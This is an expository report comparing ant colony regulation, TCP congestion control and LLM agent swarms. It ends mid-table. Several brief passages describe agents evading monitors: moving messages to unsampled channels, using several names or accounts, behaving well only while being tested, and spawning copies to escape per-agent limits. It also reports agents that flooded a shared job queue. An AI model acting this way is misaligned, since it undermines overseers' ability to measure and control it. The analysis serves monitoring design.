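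λ = 8·v·r / (π·A)

where v is their speed, r is the distance at which they detect each other and A is the area. At half a metre a second, with a range of one metre and an area of 100 square metres, a robot among 50 others has about 38 encounters a minute. If the robots doubled their speed and the monitor did not know, it would conclude that there were 100 others.

The theorem also assumes that agents start out evenly spread. If most of them start in one corner, an agent that starts elsewhere may have to cross much of the grid before it meets anyone. Until then, its density estimate will be accurate for its own surroundings but far too low for the grid as a whole.

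Ants can stay clustered even when they have room to spread out. For *Ant colonies maintain social homeostasis in the face of decreased density*, Modlmeier, Colman and colleagues (2019) filmed three colonies of carpenter ants, each with about 80 workers, before and after quadrupling their nest space. If the ants had spread out evenly, the number near any given ant would have fallen by 75%. The number within 15 millimetres fell by only a fifth, from 9.9 to 7.9, because most of the ants gathered in two of the four chambers.

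The ants did not share food less often after the expansion, and in two of the colonies they shared it more. Someone estimating density from food-sharing would have missed a fourfold change. But sharing food is deliberate and usually involves two ants at a time, so it may depend less on crowding than brief touches do.

If members of a group mix freely, doubling their number in the same space should double the contacts each one has and quadruple the total. In black garden ants, the total rises more slowly. Nicolis (2005) found that the way encounters happen can explain this shortfall without the deliberate regulation that biologists had considered.

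Robots can depart from the rule in the opposite direction. In *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026), robots programmed to avoid collisions had 87 times as many contacts when their number rose from 50 to 100, because they ran out of room to steer around one another. Among groups of ten robots, the most spread-out group had 25 contacts because each robot followed its own random heading, while more tightly packed groups had none. Contact counts can therefore be a poor guide to group size until someone has compared the two in the system concerned.

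Undetected members bias the estimate downward, and counting for longer doesn't correct it. If an agent misses 30% of its encounters, its estimate settles at 70% of the true density. Musco and colleagues leave the effect of unreliable detection as an open problem. Pratt's experiment shows an extreme case, in which mesh kept scouts from touching the crowd at a site and they behaved as though it wasn't there.

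Counting one member as several has the opposite effect. Biologists who use automatic cameras to estimate wildlife numbers often can't tell individual animals apart, so they may count the same animal each time it passes. *Cameras or Camus?* treats detections of one species as independent only if they are at least 30 minutes apart. This removes many repeats, but it can also discard a different animal that appears within 30 minutes of the first.

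### Sampling contacts between agents

A company that runs every agent on its own machines can count them directly. Counting encounters is useful when agents belong to different owners, or when storing and reading a record of every contact would cost too much.

An encounter between LLM agents could be a message, or two agents editing the same file within a minute. The rate of such contacts depends on how fast the agents work as well as on how many there are, so a swarm running a faster model could seem larger than it is. Estimating a share of the swarm is safer than estimating its total size. Musco and colleagues point out that a robot can count its encounters with robots that have some property, such as having finished a task, and divide by all its encounters. Area and speed then cancel out, provided that robots with the property move and mix like the rest. A monitor could similarly estimate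 the share of agents retrying failed requests without knowing the size of the swarm.

Where a monitor can read the channel that messages pass through, it can improve on the ants' method by picking messages at random. If a tenth of the messages in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had been about failed attempts, a random sample of 1,000 would have estimated that share with a typical error of about one percentage point. The error would have been nearly the same if there had been ten times as many messages.

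The sample has to come from the whole swarm. A thousand consecutive messages from one small group would resemble a walk on a ring, with the same few agents turning up repeatedly. Following messages from one agent to the next also biases the sample, because an agent with 100 contacts turns up about 100 times as often as an agent with one. When estimating the size of social networks, Musco and colleagues correct for this by weighting each encounter by one divided by the number of links at the place where it happens. They also discard the first part of each walk because it depends too much on where the walk started.

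Sampling often misses rare events. If one message in 10,000 shows an agent attempting something dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Sampled contacts can show that a swarm is growing or that many agents are stuck, but they can't replace checks on individual actions when a single action could do serious harm.

An agent whose goals conflict with the monitor's might distort the estimate by moving its messages to a channel the monitor doesn't sample, or by working under several names. Taking more samples would not reveal this, but the monitor might detect it by comparing the estimate with the use of something every agent needs, such as computing time.

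## Ant mills, locked-in trails and parasites: where colony regulation fails

The local rules that let a colony work without orders can also make it fail. Army ants sometimes follow one another in a circle until they die, and Argentine ants may keep to a long route after a shorter one opens. Both failures come from too much positive feedback. A small colony of Pharaoh's ants has too little, and can't keep a trail going. Parasites exploit a different weakness, the ants' trust in certain scents and sounds. An intruder that can forge these gets food from the workers.

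### Army ants that walk in circles

Army ants hunt in large raids. They are nearly blind, so each ant relies on touch and the scent left by the ants ahead. *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (Schneirla, 1944) describes a group on Barro Colorado Island in Panama that kept walking in a circle, a pattern biologists call an ant mill.

According to Schneirla, a mill can start when heavy rain makes the ants bunch together. When the rain stops, the ants at the edge of the cluster move first. They stay in contact with the others, so they walk around the cluster, laying scent. This closes the trail into a loop, and the rest of the ants follow it. Hern (2013), in *Circular mills*, quotes a description of foragers that lose contact with the main column of a raid and run in a dense circle until they all die of exhaustion.

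Ants in a mill follow the same rule that makes an ordinary trail work. Each ant follows the scent and the ant in front of it. No ant checks where the trail leads, so when the trail forms a loop, the ants keep walking in a circle.

Evaporation normally removes bad trails, but it can't remove one that ants are still walking on. Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) retells the naturalist William Beebe's 1921 account of a column of ants walking in a circuit. The column was six lines wide in many places, most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, and one circuit took two and a half hours. Heavy rain at noon nearly broke up the column for an hour, but the lines rejoined when the sun came out. The ants were still circling at midnight. By the second morning they had slowed down, and many had dropped what they were carrying. If a thousand ants share a circuit that takes two and a half hours,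 one passes any given point every nine seconds on average, so the scent there has almost no time to fade.

In red harvester ants, only foragers that come back with food stimulate others to go out, whereas army ants in a mill reinforce the trail by walking on it, whether or not they achieve anything. Counting active ants, or encounters between them, would make a mill look busy and steady. A monitor would have to measure a result, such as food reaching the nest, to detect the problem. By analogy, agents that kept handing the same task to one another would produce plenty of messages but no finished work.

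Mills that last this long are probably rare, and the title of Schneirla's paper calls the case unique. They also occur only when a group has lost contact with the rest of the raid, because ants that can still find the main column have another trail to follow. But the problem also occurs in other animals. Schneirla compared the mill with circular trails in processionary caterpillars, which also walk in file, and with fish that swim in circles.

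### Locked into the longer branch

Lock-in occurs when a group keeps to an inferior choice because past activity reinforces it. In the classic example, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989, *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*) connected a nest to food by a bridge that split into a long branch and a short one. When both branches were open from the start, colonies usually settled on the short one, because ants that took it came back sooner and scent built up faster on it. When the short branch opened only after the ants had a trail on the long one, most ants stayed on the long branch in most trials.

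Deneubourg, Goss and their colleagues described the choice at the fork with a formula:

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

- P(A) is the probability that the next ant takes branch A.
- A and B are the numbers of ants that have already passed along each branch.
- k sets how much traffic it takes before the scent matters. A larger k makes early ants choose more nearly at random.
- n sets how sharply ants respond to a difference in scent.

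For Argentine ants, k is about 20 and n is about 2. The first ant is equally likely to take either branch. After ten passages on A and none on B, the next ant takes A with probability 0.69. After 50 passages on A and 30 on B, the probability is 0.66, and after 300 on A and 30 on B, it is 0.98. The formula doesn't include branch length or food, so a shorter branch gains an advantage only if its traffic builds up faster.

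Suppose a better branch opens after 300 ants have used the old one. The next ant takes it with probability 20²/(20² + 320²), or about 0.4%. Every ant that takes the old branch lowers the chance for the one after it. These chances add up to only about 1.3 over all future ants, so we would expect just one or two ants to take the new branch, however long the colony forages.

The result depends on n being greater than one. If n were one, the new branch would start with 20/340, or about 6%, of the traffic, and on average it would keep that share instead of losing it. Lock-in this severe happens only when members respond more than proportionally to what others have done.

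An ant colony can be slower to leave a mediocre food source than a bad one. In *From food recruitment to collective decisions*, De Biseau, Deneubourg and Pasteels offered colonies of the ant *Myrmica sabuleti* a rich sugar solution after the colonies had found a weaker one. Colonies soon moved to the rich solution if the first was a tenth as strong, but stayed where they were if it was half as strong.

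### How colonies get out

The formula above treats scent as permanent, but *Optimisation in a natural system* (Reid, Sumpter and Beekman, 2011) gives the mean lifetime of the Argentine ant's trail scent as about 30 minutes. If ten ants a minute reach the fork, the scent there at any time therefore equals the amount laid in about 300 recent passages.

If we add this fading to the formula and set n to 2, the ants divide evenly between two equally good branches as long as A and B add up to less than 2k, here 40 recent passages. Above that limit the even split is unstable, and the colony settles on an uneven one where A × B = k².

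| Ants per minute at the fork | Recent passages in the scent | Share of ants on the weaker branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% |
| 2 | 60 | 13% |
| 4 | 120 | 3% |
| 10 | 300 | 0.4% |

Evaporation therefore keeps a colony flexible mainly when traffic is light. In this model, reducing traffic across the whole colony can also free it from a choice it is stuck in, but only if the reduction lasts. If traffic dropped from ten ants a minute to one, the scent would take about 100 minutes to fall below the limit. Whether throttling would free a swarm of AI agents in the same way needs to be tested by experiment.

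Mistakes can also help a colony escape a locked-in trail. Ants sometimes lose the trail or take the wrong turn at a fork. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* describes an argument by Deneubourg and colleagues that such errors can be useful, because a lost ant may find better food or a shorter path. There could therefore be an optimal level of error.

The same model gives an idea of that level. Keep the traffic at ten ants a minute, and suppose that a new branch is good enough for each ant to leave twice as much scent on it. Without errors, the colony still ignores it. Now let some ants disregard the scent and pick a branch at random:

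- If 5% of ants do this, the new branch gets stuck at about 5% of the traffic.
- If 10% do, the new branch overtakes the old one after about five hours.
- If 20% do, it takes about two hours, but afterwards roughly one ant in ten still goes down the worse branch.

In this example, errors only waste effort until their rate reaches a critical level of about 7%. Beyond that, raising the rate makes escape faster but permanently wastes more effort.

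*The role of noise in self-organized decision making*, a study of slime mould, attributes the benefit of errors to general mathematical properties of self-organized decisions, not to anything specific to ants. This is a reason to expect a similar benefit in other groups that choose by positive feedback. But an engineer can't work out from this how much randomness to give an agent, because the critical level depends on the traffic, the response and how much better the alternative is.

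Some ants also turn back partway along a path. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that black garden ants reliably chose the shorter of two paths, and used mathematical models to compare several explanations. U-turns contributed much more to the choice than the scent that ants laid while walking in both directions. The share of ants that turned back varied with the path, so the ants were responding to something other than how many ants had gone before. An ant that turns back also adds no scent to the rest of the path.

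Crowding can have a similar effect. When Grüter and colleagues' ants found no room to drink at one feeder, they left for another. The "no entry" scent used by Pharaoh's ants may also keep an attractive trail from growing too strong, according to *The Bayesian superorganism*.

The most striking evidence of flexibility comes from Reid, Sumpter and Beekman, who gave Argentine ants a one-metre maze, based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with 32,768 possible routes to sugar. The two shortest routes ran along the outer edges. Thirty colonies had 500 workers and thirty had 1,000. Half the colonies of each size could explore the maze for at least two hours before the food arrived, which let them lay exploration pheromone.

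After an hour, among colonies with a clear trail, 43% of the small ones that had not explored beforehand were using a shortest route, compared with 93% of the others. The experimenters then blocked the bridge the ants used most. An hour later, 90 to 93% of the colonies that had explored were using the remaining shortest route, compared with 73 to 79% of those that hadn't.

Argentine ants like to walk along edges, so they could have found these routes without comparing lengths. To check this, the experimenters tested another 24 colonies, blocking both outer bridges after an hour and opening one in the middle. By the end of the second hour, only seven colonies in each group still had a clear trail, mostly because the others had eaten enough. All seven that had explored beforehand and six of the seven that hadn't were using a shortest route. So the ants could find a short route away from the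 edge, but a difference of one colony is very weak evidence that exploring first helps.

Reid, Sumpter and Beekman's results are compatible with the double-bridge experiment, although the three researchers present them as contrary to earlier studies that found such ants inflexible. Their ants had to change route because the old one no longer reached the food, whereas the long branch of the double bridge still led every ant that used it to food. Ants recover well when a trail fails and badly when it is merely worse than an alternative. An overseer can't count on failures to reveal that agents are using a worse route, because every agent may still succeed.

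When the ants met the barrier, they searched nearby rather than just following the strong scent back the way they had come. At first they built a zigzag detour to the open bridge. Once traffic grew on a shorter route, the detour's scent evaporated faster than ants renewed it. Reid, Sumpter and Beekman suggest that the ants have some internal sense of direction that can override the trail.

Exploration pheromone probably helps because it lasts longer than the scent that marks food. Earlier experiments on the big-headed ant (*Pheidole megacephala*), which Reid, Sumpter and Beekman cite, suggested that a short-lived food scent and a longer-lived exploration scent together let a colony redirect its foragers quickly, even when a strong trail still leads to where food has just run out. Part of the benefit may also come from speed, since Argentine ants walked about 23% faster on a maze with exploration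 pheromone than on a clean one.

### Too few ants for a trail

Positive feedback can also be too weak. According to *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour*, ants on a double bridge choose branches at random when traffic is low, form one trail as traffic increases, and form a second when the food becomes crowded. A colony that can't form a trail has to rely on ants finding food by chance.

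Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks studied this stage in Pharaoh's ants in 2001, in work that Myers (2006), in *Phase Transitions in Insect Populations*, summarizes. Their model follows x, the number of ants at a feeder, in a colony of n ants:

dx/dt = (α + βx)(n − x) − s·x/(s + x)

An ant finds the food by itself at rate α, and each ant already there adds β to the rate at which others arrive. The last term is the rate at which ants lose the trail. Each ant on a weak trail is likely to get lost, but on a strong trail the total number lost per minute can't exceed s.

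With α = 0.0045, β = 0.00015 and s = 10, a colony of 300 ends up with about two ants at the feeder, whatever number it starts with. A colony of 700 has two stable states. It settles at about six ants at the feeder if it starts with fewer than 59 there, and at about 595 if it starts with more. Colonies above roughly 900 ants have only the busier state. The model counts every ant as a possible forager, so real colonies send far fewer.

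Scientists call this dependence on a group's past hysteresis. Udiani and colleagues' model of harvester ant foraging has it too.

In the experiment, the feeder stood 50 centimetres from the nest. In colonies of fewer than about 600 ants, the number feeding did not increase, which suggests that they couldn't sustain a trail. Larger colonies often could, though not in every trial.

To test for hysteresis, the experimenters gave colonies of 300 and 700 ants a head start by putting the feeder beside the nest until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, then moving it back to 50 centimetres. The head start did not help the smaller colonies. In the larger ones, the number of ants at the feeder rose by an average of 4.6 with the head start and 2.6 without it, plus or minus 3.3 in both cases. The model predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small compared with the spread. Myers also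 notes that some colonies may have had more foragers than others, which could explain part of the variation between trials near the critical size.

If agent swarms had a similar threshold, a small trial could be falsely reassuring. In a test, 300 agents might not draw one another into a task, while 700 of the same agents with the same instructions might do so readily. A swarm near its threshold might also behave differently from one run to the next, depending on how each run began.

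In nature, small colonies avoid the problem by depending less on trails. Beckers and Goss, in *Colony size, communication and ant foraging strategy*, compared 98 species. Among those that recruit, smaller societies tended to rely on one ant leading one or a few others. Rock ants do this in tandem runs, which are slow but need only two ants. Larger societies used scent trails, which let a single ant recruit many.

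### Forged scents and sounds

Parasites that live in ant nests send false signals, whereas the ants' signals in the failures above are genuine. The caterpillars of some large blue butterflies have skin chemicals similar to those of *Myrmica* ants. Workers that find a caterpillar carry it home and feed it as they would an ant larva, sometimes neglecting their own brood. In at least one of these species, the caterpillars and pupae also make sounds that resemble a queen's, and the workers treat them as they would a queen.

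The ants are responding normally to the caterpillar, which produces the same stimulus as a hungry larva but does not reflect a need of the colony. More sensitive workers would only serve the parasite better, and a larger reserve of idle workers would give it more nurses. Biologists created the same type of false signal when they used scented glass beads to bring harvester ants out to forage.

In the World Economic Forum article on ant colonies, Gordon suggests that forgery isn't easier because a colony has no single odour shared by every member. Each ant smells slightly different, its odour shifts over time, and it has its own changing boundary between smells it accepts and smells it rejects. An ant that has fought a stranger while foraging may afterwards reject odours that an ant inside the nest would accept. An intruder has to get past many ants with different boundaries, and only one needs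 to detect it.

If each ant has an independent 10% chance of recognizing an intruder, the colony has a 96% chance of recognizing it within 30 encounters. As with rock ant scouts approving a nest, this advantage disappears if the ants all make the same mistakes, as copies of one LLM might.

More checking also means more false alarms. If an ant had a 1% chance of mistaking a nestmate for a stranger at each encounter, about a quarter of nestmates would set off at least one alarm within 30 encounters. If a colony killed every ant that a single worker rejected, it would soon destroy itself, so the response to one rejection has to be mild.

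Gordon offers this as a suggestion, and parasites show its limits. Many pick up the colony's real odour by touching or grooming the workers. Variation between ants is then little protection, because the intruder no longer smells foreign to most workers. Dependence on their hosts helps hold parasites back in nature. A caterpillar suited to one species of *Myrmica* often does badly with another, and a parasite that wiped out the colonies around it would have nowhere left to live. Someone who forges messages to a swarm of agents faces neither limit.

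The mechanisms that free a colony from a locked-in trail don't help much against parasites either. The parasite keeps renewing its forged signal, so the signal doesn't fade, and when a worker strays to another larva, a nestmate still feeds the caterpillar. Ants could detect the fraud by checking whether the larvae they feed grow into workers, but by then they would already have fed the parasite. An agent swarm that speeds up when its members report success can be deceived in the same way, unless something other than the reports confirms that the work is done.

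## Internet congestion control: the same feedback in an engineered network

Computers on the internet also share resources without a controller directing each one. Thousands may send data across the same link, and none can tell how many others are using it. In 1986 parts of the internet almost stopped working. The engineers who repaired it used feedback that resembles the harvester ants', although they didn't get the idea from ants. They also had to deal with the fact that a sender can gain by ignoring the feedback, a problem that an ant colony largely avoids.

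### The collapse of October 1986

To send a file, a computer splits it into packets. Routers pass the packets from link to link, hold them in a queue when the next link is busy, and drop them when the queue is full. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the receiver confirms deliveries with acknowledgements, or acks. If no ack arrives before a timer runs out, the sender resends the packet.

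Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, reports that in October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. A page of 2,000 characters would have taken half a second to send before the collapse and almost seven minutes during it.

Much of the trouble came from the retransmission timer. The TCP specification suggested resending a packet if no acknowledgment arrived within twice the average round-trip time, but round-trip times vary more as a network gets busier. At 75% of capacity, Jacobson expected them to vary by a factor of sixteen. The suggested timer could cope with a load of 30% at most. Above that, senders began retransmitting packets that were only waiting in a queue. The copies made the queue longer, which delayed more acknowledgments and triggered more copies.

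Traffic stayed heavy while very little got done, as in an ant mill. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1999) describes this kind of congestion collapse as a stable condition, so waiting would not necessarily have ended it.

### How TCP sets its speed

Jacobson's fix starts from a principle called conservation of packets. Once a connection is running steadily, a new packet should enter the network only when an old one has left. Acknowledgments (acks) make this possible, because each one shows that a packet has left. They also pace the sender, since they can't come back faster than the slowest link delivers packets.

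The sender keeps a window, which is the largest number of packets it may have in transit without an ack. In Jacobson's version of TCP, the window changes like this:

1. In slow start, the window begins at one packet and grows by one for every ack. It therefore doubles every round trip, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8.
2. Above a threshold, the window grows by only about one packet per round trip. This is additive increase.
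3. If the timer runs out, the sender sets the threshold to half the current window. This is multiplicative decrease. The window itself drops to one packet, and slow start begins again.
4. If the same packet fails repeatedly, the sender waits longer before each new attempt, and the waits grow exponentially.

Suppose a packet is lost when the window is 16. The threshold becomes 8 and the window restarts at 1. The window takes three round trips to reach 8 and another eight to get back to 16, so it grows much more slowly as it nears the size at which the packet was lost.

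A missing acknowledgement is a useful sign of congestion because, on most paths, fewer than 1% of packets were damaged in transit. But the sign is reliable only if the timer is, so Jacobson also made the timer allow for variation in round-trip times as well as their average.

The sender has to keep increasing its window because the network gives no signal when capacity becomes free. If two senders each use half a link and one stops, the other will leave half the link idle unless it tries sending more. The increase is gradual because senders can overload a network much faster than it can clear the backlog.

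Jacobson tested these rules with four simultaneous one-megabyte transfers over a link that could carry about 25 kilobytes a second. Without congestion avoidance, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were retransmissions, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With congestion avoidance, 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the senders used the whole link. Two connections ran at 8 kilobytes a second and two at 4.5, so the rules prevented collapse without producing equal shares. The slower two were sending to machines whose older software delayed acks, so their packets went out in larger bursts and were lost more often.

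TCP has changed since then. A later version called CUBIC replaces the steady increase with a cubic growth curve, as *CCA Reimagined* (2026) notes.

### Two senders on one link

*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) explains why adding and halving tend to equalize shares. In their model, each user receives one bit of feedback indicating whether the shared resource is overloaded. No user knows the resource's capacity or how many others share it.

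Suppose a link overloads when two senders together reach 40 packets per round trip. Sender A is at 36 and sender B is at 4. Both halve their rates, to 18 and 2, then each adds one packet per round trip until the total reaches 40 again. This example leaves out slow start to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Round trips since the first overload | A | B | Gap | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 4 | 32 | 0.61 |
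| 10 | 28 | 12 | 16 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 22 | 18 | 4 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 21 | 19 | 2 | 1.00 |

Adding the same amount to both leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both cuts it in half. The fairness column uses Chiu and Jain's index, (Σx)² / (n·Σx²), where x is each user's share and n is the number of users. The index is 1 when all shares are equal and 1/n when one user has everything.

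Other rules don't have this effect. If both senders responded to overload by subtracting two packets, they would drop from 36 and 4 to 34 and 2, climb back to 36 and 4, and repeat this cycle indefinitely. If they halved their packets and then grew by the same percentage, A would always have nine times as many as B. On an ant trail, positive feedback can make a small lead permanent, but here each overload reduces the lead.

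The proof assumes that every user gets the same feedback at the same time and responds before the next signal. Chiu and Jain warn that convergence isn't guaranteed when delays differ greatly. Floyd and Fall note that on the real internet, a connection's throughput varies inversely with its round-trip time, so a connection with half the round-trip time of another gets about twice the data rate. LLM agents under a similar rule would probably show the same bias, with fast agents recovering their share sooner than slow ones.

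### How far the "Anternet" comparison holds

Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *Anternet*, argue that harvester ants use an algorithm that corresponds to three states of TCP: slow start, congestion avoidance and time-out. Returning foragers correspond to acknowledgements (acks). Prabhakar calls the two algorithms "essentially the same" in the Stanford Report (Carey, 2012).

The comparison with acks is a good one. In the harvester rule, each departure lowers the departure rate by q and puts one more ant outside, while each return raises the rate by c and brings one ant in. If c equals q and there is no decay, then

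departure rate + q × (number of ants outside)

stays constant as long as the rate is above its floor. With q at 0.05, 0.8 departures a second and five-minute trips, 240 ants are outside. If trips lengthen to ten minutes, departures settle at about 0.41 a second with about 248 ants outside. A TCP sender with a fixed window behaves almost identically, since doubling the round-trip time halves its rate while the number of packets in transit stays the same. In both systems, a count of successful returns limits how much is exposed at once, even if nobody measures the delay.

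But TCP also changes its window to find out how much the network can carry, and the ants' rule resembles TCP less in this respect. When each returning ant triggers more than one departure, the number of foragers grows by a percentage with every round of trips. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* therefore classifies the ants' rule as multiplicative increase and multiplicative decrease. This rule can use all the available food, but it preserves differences between colonies. Neighbouring colonies compete for seeds, so there is no reason to expect natural selection to favour equal shares.

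The parallel with slow start is looser. Jacobson designed slow start to prevent a large wave of packets by starting with a single packet, whereas Carey describes it as a large wave that tests the available bandwidth and likens it to the first foragers to go out. A colony's early foraging can also grow quickly from a few ants, but it sometimes overshoots on dry mornings.

Carey puts the ants' time-out at 20 minutes without returns, after which no more foragers leave. After a time-out, TCP keeps trying, one packet at a time and at increasing intervals, which is closer to the minimum rate in the harvester rule. TCP packets are also numbered, so a sender can work out which one is missing and send a copy. A waiting ant doesn't know which forager is late, and the colony can't resend a forager that has died.

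The two systems also regulate different things. Senders cause congestion, so they can relieve it by sending less. A colony can't raise the humidity by staying in the nest, and the right number of ants outside depends on the weather and the seed supply as well as on how many others are foraging.

Some of the resemblance may come from how Prabhakar built the model. Gordon had already worked out from experiments how returning foragers affect departures, and Prabhakar then recognized the pattern from TCP. Carey calls the result a "TCP-influenced algorithm" and says that it almost exactly matched the ants' behaviour, but the journal article shows that the rule fitted some trials badly. In that article, Prabhakar and colleagues more cautiously compare the ants with "computer networks" in general and say that the details of the correspondence need further work.

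Prabhakar told Carey that the ants could have influenced the design of the internet if this discovery had come in the 1970s. Engineers might well have learned from the ants to let returns set the pace of departures, but the ants' rule doesn't include the combination of adding and halving that lets competing senders share a link.

### Senders that ignore the signal

TCP works only if senders slow down when they lose packets. Floyd (2000) points out in *Congestion Control Principles* that connections share a link fairly only when all of them run compatible congestion control. A sender that ignores losses can take the capacity that others give up.

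Floyd and Fall simulated this with three TCP connections and one sender that used UDP, a simpler protocol, at a constant rate. The router served packets in order of arrival. As the UDP sender's rate rose, the TCP connections kept backing off until they got almost none of the link. When the router instead took packets from each sender in turn, a simple form of fair queueing, the UDP sender got no more than about a quarter of the link.

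Users can't enforce cooperation themselves, because they don't know whom they are competing against. Floyd and Fall conclude that the incentive to cooperate has to come from the network.

Even with fair queueing, most of a link's capacity can be wasted. In another simulation, one TCP connection shared a link with three UDP senders, whose packets then had to cross a second link with only 9% of the first one's capacity. The UDP senders kept sending at full speed, so a router dropped most of their packets after they had crossed the shared link. When packets were served in order of arrival, useful traffic fell to 10% of the shared link's capacity. Fair queueing raised it only to 35%, roughly the quarter that went to TCP plus the 9% that the second link could deliver. Similarly, giving coding agents equal access to a model wouldn't help much if they produced far more code than anyone could review.

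Routers therefore also need a way to recognize senders that don't slow down. Floyd and Fall calculated the highest rate that an ordinary TCP connection could reach at a given loss rate:

T ≤ 1.22 × B / (R × √p)

- T is the sending rate in bytes a second.
- B is the packet size in bytes.
- R is the round-trip time in seconds.
- p is the fraction of packets lost.

This follows from the way the window grows and halves. If a packet goes missing each time the window reaches W, the window falls to W/2 and takes W/2 round trips to recover. The sender transmits about 3W²/8 packets in that time, so p is about 8/(3W²). The average window is three quarters of W, and substituting for W gives the formula.

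With 1,460-byte packets, a 0.06-second round trip and 1% loss, the limit is about 297,000 bytes a second. At 4% loss, it is half that. A router could restrict a sender that exceeds the limit while the link is congested. But this test would miss some offenders, because the router usually doesn't know the sender's true round-trip time and the formula greatly overestimates TCP's rate when losses are heavy.

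Another of their tests needs no formula. The router treats a sender as unresponsive if the sender's loss rate more than quadruples and it doesn't cut its traffic by at least 10%. A router could run this test deliberately, by dropping more of one sender's packets and watching whether it slows down. An overseer could test an agent the same way, by refusing some of its requests before there is an emergency. An agent that recognized the test might slow down only while it lasted.

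Routers can find the heaviest senders without counting every packet. Under active queue management, a router starts dropping packets at random before its queue is full, which causes TCP senders to slow down. The dropped packets are a random sample of arriving packets, so a sender that accounts for a fifth of them probably accounts for about a fifth of the traffic.

Senders can get around such limits by opening more connections. If a sender splits its traffic over four connections, one lost packet halves only one of them and reduces the total by an eighth instead of a half. The four together then grow four times as fast as a single connection. Floyd and Fall suggest counting all traffic between the same two addresses as one flow. The equivalent for agents would be a limit on each owner rather than each agent, because an agent may be able to start copies of itself.

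Even so, Floyd and Fall intended these measures to catch a few offenders among many cooperative senders. They didn't expect any mechanism at a single router to prevent collapse if most senders ignored congestion. The alternative is to admit traffic only when enough capacity is reserved along its whole route.

### Retry storms and AI agents

Retries can still bring down large systems. In October 2025, a fault made one of Amazon's main databases unreachable, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). The system that manages Amazon's physical servers needed the database to regularly renew its lease on each server, and many leases lapsed before engineers restored the database at 2:25 a.m. Renewing them took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

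AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they throttled incoming work and began restarting some of the machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, three hours after the original fault ended. AWS planned to limit incoming work based on queue length, so that the throttle would act before people noticed a problem.

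AI agents can overload a shared service in a similar way. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) ran 11 coding agents at once through one account with a limit on requests. Three failed after connection errors, and each had already used about 45,000 tokens. The researchers then built a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the model and controls the flow of requests. It gradually raises the number of simultaneous requests it allows, and halves that number after an error or when responses slow down. If at least half of 20 recent requests fail, it blocks all requests for ten seconds, then lets one through as a test.

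In simulations with 10 to 50 agents, 72 to 100% failed without the proxy and 0 to 18% failed with it. With five agents, none failed either way. Limiting simultaneous requests was not enough on its own: 9 of 11 agents still failed in one such test. The most important feature was retrying failed requests automatically.

Retries caused the collapse of 1986, but they help here because the proxy roughly doubles its wait before each new attempt, adds a random delay so that agents don't all return at once, and limits how many requests are active. Retries also had an advantage in the simulation because its agents gave up at the first error that reached them. Most of the tests used a mock server, so they show that the method can work but not how much it would help a large swarm of real agents.

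*CONCUR* (2026) applies TCP's rule to agents, treating the number of active agents as the window. When the server runs low on memory, the system pauses some agents and keeps their state so they can resume later. It pauses them only between steps, which avoids interrupting an action halfway through. A throttle for agents that edit files or make payments would need the same precaution.

Neither system depends on the agents choosing to slow down. But a proxy controls only the requests that pass through it, and an agent with another account could bypass it. The company that runs the model can enforce a limit more reliably, because every request for that model must reach its servers.

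## LLM agents sharing a codebase, a queue or a market without a manager

HiveMind and CONCUR limit agents from outside, but other experiments leave the agents to regulate themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic published a series of experiments in which copies of its Claude models shared a queue, a codebase or a market, usually with nobody in charge. Engineers have also run agents this way on large software projects. The agents did best when their tasks hardly overlapped. When they competed for something scarce, they tended to rush for it at the same time.

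### The flooded job queue

In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

A single agent can get more slots by asking more often. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and each free slot goes to the next request that arrives. Each agent gets about a tenth of the slots. If one agent speeds up to 30 requests a second, it gets about three quarters of them. Once the other nine do the same, each is back to a tenth, but the system now receives 300 requests a second instead of ten. As in the internet's congestion collapse, the agents respond to a shortage by adding traffic, which does not add capacity.

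Anthropic doesn't report the system's capacity, so the 117 accepted jobs may have been all it could take. The run is good evidence that the agents wasted requests, but it doesn't show that the volume of requests reduced the number of jobs accepted. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents agree on rules might help, depending on their prompts and on how readily the model collaborates.

### Copies that choose alike

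The agents flooded the queue partly because they all had the same idea. Anthropic also saw this similarity when 30 agents running the same model came online together to build a game. Of those, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen any name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a swarm to work together and have each agent create something impressive. Over half the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

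Agents that make similar choices do more harm when they all go to the same resource than when they pick the same branch name. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured this with a traffic game in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Each day, 50 agents chose between two identical roads. A road taken by n of the N agents had a travel time of 20 + 80n/N minutes, so everyone needed 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all took the same road. The agents ran GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned off, and each knew its own roads and travel times from the past five days. Ezaki and colleagues varied the message that all the agents received.

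| Daily message | Average travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all changed roads every day |
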